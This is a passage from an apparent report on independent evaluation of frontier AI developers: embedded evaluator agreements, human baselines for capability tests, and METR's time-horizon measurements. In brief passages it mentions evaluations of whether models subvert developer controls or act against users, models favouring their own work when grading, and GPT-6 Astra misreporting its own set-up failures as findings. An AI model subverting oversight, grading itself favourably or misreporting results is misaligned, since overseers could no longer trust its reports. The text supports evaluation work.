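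| Goodfire at OpenAI | Help to monitor and debug training | The models' internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that divides control between the two organizations. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will publish those requests and say which ones OpenAI refused. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but it can't publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including those findings.

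Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts what Apollo may publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety check failed during training, Apollo can report this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that its staff volunteer.

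METR has more freedom at OpenAI. Its assessment covers only one training run, but METR sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. He also relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

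### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Several researchers told NPR that the November agreements fell far short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said such conversations matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

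OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI was not required to run, but notes that the company presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

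Whether narrow access is enough depends on the assessment. Without reading Slack, Transluce can probably judge the tests that OpenAI shows it, but it would have trouble discovering a problem that OpenAI had never written a test for. Apollo's task is broader, and the limits hinder it more. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

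### Minimum conditions and design choices

On September 18, between the promises and the agreements, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter through the AI Evaluator Forum, which also maintains a standard for evaluators' working terms. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

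- Evaluators control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and never makes payment depend on their findings.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can communicate freely with the developer's board. The developer may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
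- The developer can't retaliate, for example through lawsuits, when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can rely on keeping their funding.
- Evaluators have the same relevant access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for organisations that would benefit from these conditions, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio. That is a reason to check whether an assessment needs the conditions, and most of them are justified. An evaluator who can't speak privately to staff will miss things, and one who fears losing funding may soften their findings.

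METR's agreement with Anthropic nearly meets the access condition, but OpenAI's scoped agreements do not. A consultancy may find the condition about other business harder to meet than a nonprofit would. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's main business includes helping companies and governments use AI. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

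The letter lists conditions but gives little detail on how to organise an assessment. Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, propose a way to do it. They would first assess how a developer monitors its own AI agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models behave as intended. Evaluators could draw on the company's systems, documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues think a developer that refuses a request for information should give the evaluator a specific reason.

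An assessment can last for a fixed time, for as long as the evaluators need, or indefinitely. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because models change quickly and evaluators need to see whether the company's fixes work. Anthropic's ongoing arrangement is closer to this than Transluce's six-week pilot, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

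Visits of any length could happen when the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events, or unannounced. A developer that picks the date can prepare for the visit. Charnock and colleagues want serious incidents and major changes to trigger targeted investigations, even where evaluators are already present.

They would settle access, security rules, independence and legal protections before work begins. Public disclosure could range from silence about the review to a detailed report, and they recommend the latter at least every quarter, including any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would say which redactions affected its conclusions. They recognise that developers may worry that evaluators will uncover misconduct that damages the company's reputation or creates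 legal trouble. Clear publication rules can reduce that worry, but a right to remove findings merely because they are embarrassing would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

### Does closeness erode independence?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, under which an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

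Moving evaluators into the developer's offices could make them more concerned about keeping good relations with the developer, because they would see its staff every day and rely on them for help. That concern already shaped the *Frontier Risk Report*.

Evaluators have some protection against these pressures. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a developer's money to survive. Apollo Research doesn't let anyone with a financial interest in a company evaluate it. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which can delay a move into a conflicting job. Using several evaluators makes it less likely that one set of friendships will shape all the findings.

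METR's conduct so far is better evidence of its independence than these rules are. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the October agreement, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to NPR, the assessment raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have had good reason to play down such a finding. Still, one report from the first weeks can't show how METR will behave after several years.

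Gyges's point about authority remains unanswered. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but American bank examiners have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic allows it. Outside funding can keep METR operating if Anthropic ends the arrangement, but it can't restore METR's access.

### Conclusions without published evidence

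Anthropic says it invites outside evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators examine this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Another objection is that if they can't publish the evidence, readers must trust METR instead of Anthropic.

Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field is not ready for readers to trust evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make structured safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. People can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing a company's books because accountants follow shared, public rules. AI evaluators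 have no equivalent rules for this risk, so their readers need to see more of the evidence. In METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that the company redacted could be interpreted in more than one way.

One reply is that an outside evaluator can still add something if its interests differ from the developer's. It can also tell readers what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an evaluator's right to explain its working conditions and limits "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential to the pilot. If Apollo reports finding no problem but says OpenAI refused it the relevant records, readers know to give the result little weight. They still can't check Apollo's reasoning about the records it did see.

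Changing what evaluators assess would answer Cotra more directly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this pattern and covers four claims, one of which is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Other researchers can argue about what would count as evidence for that claim, and later incidents can contradict it, even if the original records stay secret.

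Withholding evidence also weakens a reassurance more than a warning. If an embedded evaluator reports a serious problem that its host would rather keep quiet, readers have some reason to believe it without seeing the proof. A finding that all is well deserves much less confidence when most of the supporting evidence has been removed. Transluce and the AI Evaluator Forum letter accept that embedded evaluation can't replace public transparency, and they also call for wider access for other researchers.

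## How is a human baseline built, and what can it show?

To build a human baseline, evaluators inside or outside a company choose a group of people, give them the same tasks as the model under fixed conditions, and score their answers. How they do each step can raise or lower the human score, sometimes by enough to reverse the conclusion about how the model compares with people.

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much test conditions can change a human baseline. They took 960 questions about pictures from ten published tests and shared them among 100 people online, varying how long people saw each picture and whether they read the question first. Average accuracy was 67% when people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models that answered the same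 questions, 13 beat people in the first condition, but only six beat people in the second. The questions weren't about weapons or hacking, but the designers of a safety test have at least as many choices to make.

### Choosing the people

The threat model determines whose performance is relevant. In the invented case, the fear is that the model helps a novice get past a failed laboratory procedure. A baseline of novices would show only whether the model knows more than the person asking it, which is an easy test to pass. A baseline of biologists with doctorates would show whether the model could replace the adviser the novice lacks. Graduate students fall between the two, since they may know the techniques but not the particular organism. For a threshold about new kinds of weapons, the relevant baseline is a specialist or a team of specialists.

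A team can set a far higher baseline than its members would individually. Suppose three specialists each answer 55% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of them will be right on 91% of the questions (1 − 0.45³), so the team would score 91% if it always recognised a correct answer. Real colleagues share gaps in knowledge and sometimes choose the wrong answer, so they would score lower, though probably still above 55%.

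The word "expert" can also cover people with very different knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns that an expert's field may have little to do with the threat. In its invented example of a good report, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens but 58.3% on questions about delivering them. An evaluator who gives people only questions from their own field will therefore get a higher baseline than one who gives everyone the whole test.

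Even people with the same qualification can perform very differently. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI work, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. Their accuracy averaged about 37% but ranged from 0% to about 90% (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). A model that scored 60% on those tasks would be well above the average but still far below the best performance.

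A human baseline set too high for the threat makes a false negative more likely, while setting it too low makes a false positive more likely.

### Recruitment, pay, time and tools

Evaluators can find experts through professional networks, referrals, or by writing to people who have published relevant papers. Each route favours some people over others, and experts from a single research group may share the same training and blind spots. Evaluators then have to screen out people who aren't trying. Kang and colleagues put eight attention checks in their main study and excluded anyone who failed more than two. Such screening is a legitimate way to raise the baseline. Removing people because they scored badly would also raise it, but the remaining group would no longer represent the experts the evaluators set out to measure.

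Elicitation matters for people as well as models. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. Without these, a group produces a low baseline, which makes the model seem more dangerous than it is. In their hypothetical example, panel members earn $200 an hour, plus up to $200 more for a high score. Evaluators may refine a model's prompts over many trials, while a human participant sees the instructions once, so a short training session with sample questions makes the comparison fairer.

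A time limit can change what a test measures. A virologist with five minutes per question must work mostly from memory, but given a whole day can read papers and check calculations. In the picture study, letting people look for as long as they liked added about 9 points to their accuracy, and showing them the question beforehand added another 5. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that evaluators should often imitate the conditions likely attackers would face. This is a reason to set generous limits, since an attacker may have months. Evaluators also use the time people need as a separate measure.

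The tools participants may use also affect the baseline. Banning web searches lowers it below what the experts could do in their normal work. Allowing an AI model raises it, but the baseline then measures people working with AI, which is what an uplift trial studies. Evaluators therefore often want to allow ordinary searches and specialist software but ban AI assistants, and online participants may break that rule unless someone checks.

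The model needs resources comparable to the participants', which Claude Mythos 5.1 may have lacked on Anthropic's RNA design task.

### The same questions, scored in the same way

A human score is comparable with a model's score only if the person and the model did the same task. Evaluators often shorten a test for people to save money, or rebuild it as an online form because they had designed it for a machine. Either change can make one version of the test easier than the other.

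The answer format alone can greatly affect accuracy. Kang and colleagues had cut their questions to two answer options. When they restored the original two to five, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. The comparison remained fair because humans and models had the same options.

Differences in test format can distort comparisons, as results from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test show. The recommended version requires a person or model to identify every correct statement in a list, while an easier version requires only one correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI used the easier version, on which its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google also used an easier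 version for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the available expert scores came from the harder one, so comparing them directly makes the model look stronger than it is.

Evaluators must also decide how many people answer each question. In the picture study, between four and nine online participants answered each question under each condition. When only five people answer a question, the share who get it right is a crude estimate of its difficulty, although the average over hundreds of questions can still be fairly precise. An evaluator who uses too few people per question therefore learns little about the questions that matter most to the threat.

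Finally, the evaluators summarize the human results as an average, a best score, a percentile, or the group's most common answer. A published human score may not have been meant for comparison with models. For V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but participants in the picture study, who couldn't zoom in, reached only 60.6% under the best conditions. According to Kang and colleagues, the original score was meant to show that people could solve the tasks, so it wasn't a careful estimate of how people perform under a model's conditions.

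### Is 60% above expert level?

Suppose that 20 experts take a test of 100 troubleshooting questions. They average 55%, with a standard deviation of 15 points (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average). The model scores 60%. Its 5-point lead depends partly on which experts took part and which questions the evaluators happened to write, so the lead by itself doesn't establish that the model is "above expert level".

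The experts' average has a standard error of 15/√20, or about 3.4 points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value an unlimited sample would give. For the model's score, it is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 points. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the lead is √(3.4² + 4.9²), or about 6 points, which is larger than the lead. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from the model scoring about 7 points below the experts to about 17 points above them.

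So the evaluator can't claim that the model is better than the average expert. But the data don't establish that the two are equal either, since they are also compatible with a 15-point lead for the model. An evaluator who hopes to rule out a capability should look at the top of the interval, because the largest plausible lead is the most dangerous case.

Recruiting more experts helps less than one might expect:

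| Experts | Questions | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for a 5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.9 points | −7 to 17 points |
| 80 | 100 | 5.2 points | −5 to 15 points |
| 20 | 400 | 4.2 points | −3 to 13 points |
| 80 | 400 | 3.0 points | −1 to 11 points |

With only 100 questions, most of the uncertainty comes from which questions were chosen, so quadrupling the panel reduces the standard error by less than a point. Even 80 experts and 400 questions would not quite be enough to establish a 5-point lead. Running the model ten times on the same 100 questions would reduce the random variation in its answers, but not the uncertainty about how it would do on other questions.

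The choice of threshold matters as much as the precision. The model's 60% beats the sample's average expert, but if the experts' scores follow a bell curve, it falls 14 points short of their 90th percentile, about 74% (55 + 1.28 × 15), and 8 points short of their 80th, about 68%. Evaluators who pick the percentile after seeing the score can pick one that supports the conclusion they prefer, which is a good reason to choose it beforehand.

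When people and the model have answered the same questions, a paired analysis gives a more precise comparison because it removes much of the variation caused by some questions being hard for everyone. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the share of experts who were right from the model's result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), then averages the 100 differences. The average is still 5 points. If the model's results and the experts' are moderately correlated across questions, the differences might have a standard deviation of 42 points, which gives a standard error of 42/√100, or 4.2 points. That is still too large to establish a 5-point lead, but it would establish a 9-point lead, which the independent calculation would not.

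This smaller error applies to a comparison with these particular 20 experts. To draw a conclusion about experts in general, the evaluator must also allow for the chance that another 20 would have done better or worse. One way is to redraw both the experts and the questions at random from the data many times and see how much the lead varies. This requires keeping a record of each person's answer to each question, not just the totals.

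Pairing also shows where people and models differ. In the picture study, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people missed even when they took their time. For the stronger models, about three quarters of these questions came from three of the ten tests. Similarly, the invented model might tie with the experts overall but do far better than they do on the failures that stop novices.

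### Baselines in biology and cyber tests

TroubleshootingBench, one of the tests on which GPT-6 Astra scored above the expert baseline, has one of the better-designed baselines in OpenAI's system card. Its laboratory procedures are unpublished, so neither the experts nor the model could have just recalled the answers.

The bar was set by 12 experts, a small sample for estimating a percentile. Their 80th percentile lies between the third-best and fourth-best scores, so one unusually strong or weak recruit could shift it. If the experts' scores varied as much as in the worked example, the bar would have a standard error of about 6 points, and Astra's 12-point lead would have one of about 7. The result would then be evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that Astra exceeds the bar.

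SecureBio's virology result for GPT-6.2 Astra is much less sensitive to such errors, because ordinary variation in the choice of experts or questions would not explain a lead of about 40 points. There is still doubt about what the test measures, since a model can be better than virologists at diagnosing a failed experiment without being able to guide a novice through fixing it.

Cyber evaluators can more often do without a human score, since a working attack demonstrates the ability by itself. Comparing the model with people still helps to show how much the result matters. If a moderately skilled security tester could carry out the same attack in an afternoon, the model gives attackers little they couldn't get by hiring someone, but its success is much more alarming if only a handful of specialists could do it.

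### What developers should report

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society in drawing up STREAM. The standard covers 28 items in all, and for each of them there is a minimum and a requirement for full credit. These are the items on human baselines:

| | Minimum | For full credit, also |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number of participants and their qualifications, including the field and experience of any "experts" | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias in the group |
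| Results | Average or another suitable summary | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of summary, and differences between the human and model tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and tools available | Pay or other incentives, time spent on a typical question, and problems such as poor motivation |

Developers should include these details in their own reports even if somebody else ran the human study. Readers need the number of experts and the spread of their scores to repeat the calculation above and judge whether a 5-point lead is meaningful.

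However, STREAM grades only the reporting, not the quality of the study. A developer could earn full credit by openly describing a baseline of only three graduate students, though readers would at least know to give it little weight.

Reed and colleagues, who also worked on STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. For each of the 23 criteria, Reed and colleagues counted the best example in any of the reports. By that measure, developers at least partly met 16 criteria, including eight in full. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

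Individual tests scored lower than this combined record. The best-documented test in the o3 report, ProtocolQA, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, no test met more than five of 19. The grading involved judgement, so two of the three researchers usually scored each test separately before all three discussed it. They also invited the companies to object.

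Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but left out human scores, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it matched experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Even allowing for the mismatch in the virology test, this comparison gives a very different impression from a modest improvement on the previous model. OpenAI and Anthropic had both included expert scores for virology, so Google could easily have done the same.

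Human baselines are also poorly reported outside safety testing. Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers introducing tests of visual question answering and found that only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those 49, 28 didn't say how many people took part. Only one paper stated a time limit. Some of the studies may have been carefully run, as Kang and colleagues say, but a reader can't tell whether a published score resembles their 67% condition or their 81% one.

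### Equal on an index, unequal at work

A baseline can meet every requirement in STREAM and still compare people and models on the wrong task. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of an index that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch has also tested models on its own work, judging the results as it would judge an employee's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% by this standard, 17 points below Fable, and that none of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

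Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of testing, held in October, with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and research planning. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch scored the work against a rubric listing the requirements it would apply to a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that a model scoring 65% is not necessarily two thirds of the way to that point, since it may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in that round.

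GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, where a competent researcher would have suspected the set-up. This error would be hard to detect with a test that only compares answers with a key, but the judgement needed to avoid it matters for any threshold that concerns AI doing research without people.

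Epoch's standard is limited as a human comparison because it describes what staff should achieve rather than their measured results, and real employees may sometimes fall short of it. The October round also had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each, so a few lucky or unlucky results could have shifted a model's average considerably. The outcome also depends on which people the models are compared with. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not at the level it would expect of an employee.

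Epoch graded by hand, which is slow, but automated grading could have distorted the comparison. Models in the November study preferred their own work to better work by people. If one of them had done the grading, the human baseline would have seemed lower than it was. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators who grade with a model to report whether they have checked it against human graders, and how often the two agreed.

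### When there is no useful baseline

Expert baselines are expensive. The hypothetical panel in STREAM has 15 people working for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which would cost up to $24,000 before bonuses for a single test. A developer that wants good baselines for ten tests would need ten times as much, and would have to pay again whenever it replaced a test that had become too easy.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that replacing test questions will become steadily more expensive. In its economic model, a question is most useful for telling the best models apart when its difficulty is close to the limit of what those models can do. It loses value once models can answer it easily or it has leaked into their training data. Evaluators must therefore keep writing harder questions, which fewer and fewer people can write. Those people are usually the best candidates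 for an expert baseline, but anyone who wrote the questions can't take the test.

Esposito and Zhang assume without proof that the cost rises faster and faster with difficulty. Their evidence on the scarcity of experts comes from a commercial labour platform, micro1, and covers just over a thousand professionals. Still, a narrow field may not have 20 suitable specialists, and then no budget can reduce the standard error to the level the evaluators want.

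Some tasks, such as making a prohibited substance, are too dangerous or unlawful to give to volunteers. Even written questions may fall under export controls, which can restrict who may take part and add months of approvals. Evaluators can substitute a harmless organism or a less sensitive procedure, but they need a separate argument that success on the substitute predicts success on the real task.

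Models may also surpass every expert the evaluators can find. In the accounting study, OpenAI's o3 outscored the average accountant in spring 2025. By October 2026, recent models scored at or near 100%, and Barton reports that Claude Opus 5 was right on all 20 attempts. Evaluators could use the human score of 37% to tell when models overtook junior accountants, but they could no longer use it to tell how far ahead the models were or which was best. Harder tasks can restore some of that information. Evaluators can also ask experts to judge the model's work, but the experts may miss errors in work they couldn't have done themselves.

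STREAM allows developers to omit a human baseline that would be infeasible or uninformative, provided that they explain why. They should also offer another way to interpret the score. For example, a panel of specialists can estimate in advance what scores would be worrying, perhaps through a Delphi process, in which experts give their views over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. This costs less than testing the experts, but the resulting threshold reflects their beliefs about the threat, and nobody has measured whether a person with that score could carry it out.

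A developer whose model is not among the most capable can instead compare it with a stronger model already in use. McCaslin and colleagues warn that small increases can add up if developers rely on such comparisons alone. For example, a developer that accepts each new model because it scores only 5 points above the last will have accepted a rise of 25 points after five releases, without checking whether that level is dangerous.

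## How is human working time used to measure an AI model?

The baselines described so far record how many tasks people get right. METR instead records how long people take, and uses those times as a scale of difficulty. A model's time horizon is the human working time at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. The scale runs from seconds to days, so METR can use it to compare models released years apart, whereas most tests are far too hard for the older models or too easy for the newer ones.

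### From human attempts to a curve

METR starts with self-contained tasks whose results a computer can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of these tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

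METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. For three people, it multiplies their times together and takes the cube root. If they finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. One of the original study's main authors estimates, in a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

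The model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms to base 2, every doubling of the task's length counts as a step of the same size. METR chooses the values of h and b that best fit the model's passes and failures.

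Suppose the horizon h is 4 hours and b is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−0.6 × 2)), or about 77%. For a four-hour task, the two logarithms cancel, so the chance is exactly 50%.

| Time a person needs | Model's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
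| 16 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length t at which p is 0.8. At that length, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by b, which is 0.6, gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours, or about 48 minutes.

The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of little more than a minute, but that figure is unreliable because two numbers determine the whole curve, so the model's results on hard tasks affect its predicted success on easy ones. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of length, according to METR's note, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

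*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that even METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If so, the 48 minutes in the example should be about five. The error would matter less for forecasts of when models will reach a given level, which the same analysis shifts by at most about a year.

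In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

### What happens if the human times are wrong

If METR's participants all worked at half the speed of a developer's own engineers, every task would appear to take twice as long as it would if the engineers had set the times. In general, if an error multiplies every task time t by a constant k, the fitted horizon h is also multiplied by k. The fitted curve's predictions do not change, because log₂(kh) − log₂(kt) = log₂ h − log₂ t.

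This error doesn't affect the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. If horizons grow from one hour to two and then four, a twofold error would make the estimates two, four and eight hours, which is still two doublings over the same period.

An error that affects only the long tasks changes the trend. Suppose the best horizon appears to rise from one hour to eight in a year, doubling three times, or once every four months. If the tasks listed at eight hours really take people four, the horizon doubled only twice, or once every six months.

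### How METR timed people

METR timed the original participants in 2024 and early 2025 for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method with about 170 tasks. The participants had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. At most a few people completed each task. For some tasks METR had no reliable human time, so it used experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

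Estimated times are most common for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring new models. In the original suite, only six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more had human timings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision of the suite, raised the number of these long tasks to 31, but people had timed only five of them.

METR also excluded failed attempts when it calculated task lengths. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, whose author wrote one of the tasks, says that participants had an incentive to drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that METR effectively stopped most attempts at eight hours. For example, if four of ten people finish a task in two, three, five and seven hours, and the other six are still working at the eight-hour limit, the recorded length is 3.8 hours, although most of the group needed more than eight.

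METR leaves out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. There is also an error in the other direction, because participants came to each task without knowing the project and so probably took longer than a professional who worked on it every day. METR compares the participants to new employees or freelance contractors.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks the calculation to account for the small number of attempts, failed attempts and estimated times. The results support METR's trend more strongly than its individual horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to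 47%.

ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people's times. This error moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5's original estimate of about 2 hours 15 minutes would then range from about one hour to just over five. An error of this size could undermine a safety argument that depends on whether a model's horizon is two hours or four.

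The reanalysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than METR's typical participant would need. Recent models' estimated horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, it replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks in the flat range are about equally hard for a model, so an improving model's horizon can rise through that range quickly. A rise from 3 to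 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

The choice of tasks has altered the recent trend more than ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times did. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. With older models lower and newer ones higher, the trend became steeper:

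| Models released | Doubling time, original suite (170 tasks) | Doubling time, revised suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using original results for the models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The faster doubling since 2023 appears in both suites, so the revision didn't cause it. But its exact pace depends partly on which tasks METR had available.

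### The ceiling of the task suite

METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon precisely only if its task suite contains many tasks that the model passes about half the time. By early 2026, the best models were passing most of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software engineering tasks at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

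METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

A simplified calculation shows why the intervals become so wide. Suppose a suite has ten eight-hour tasks and nothing longer, b is 0.6 as before, and those ten tasks alone determine the horizon. A model that passes six of them has a horizon of about 13 hours, and one that passes eight has a horizon of about 40. Passing two more tasks roughly triples the horizon, and a fault in either task could account for part of that difference.

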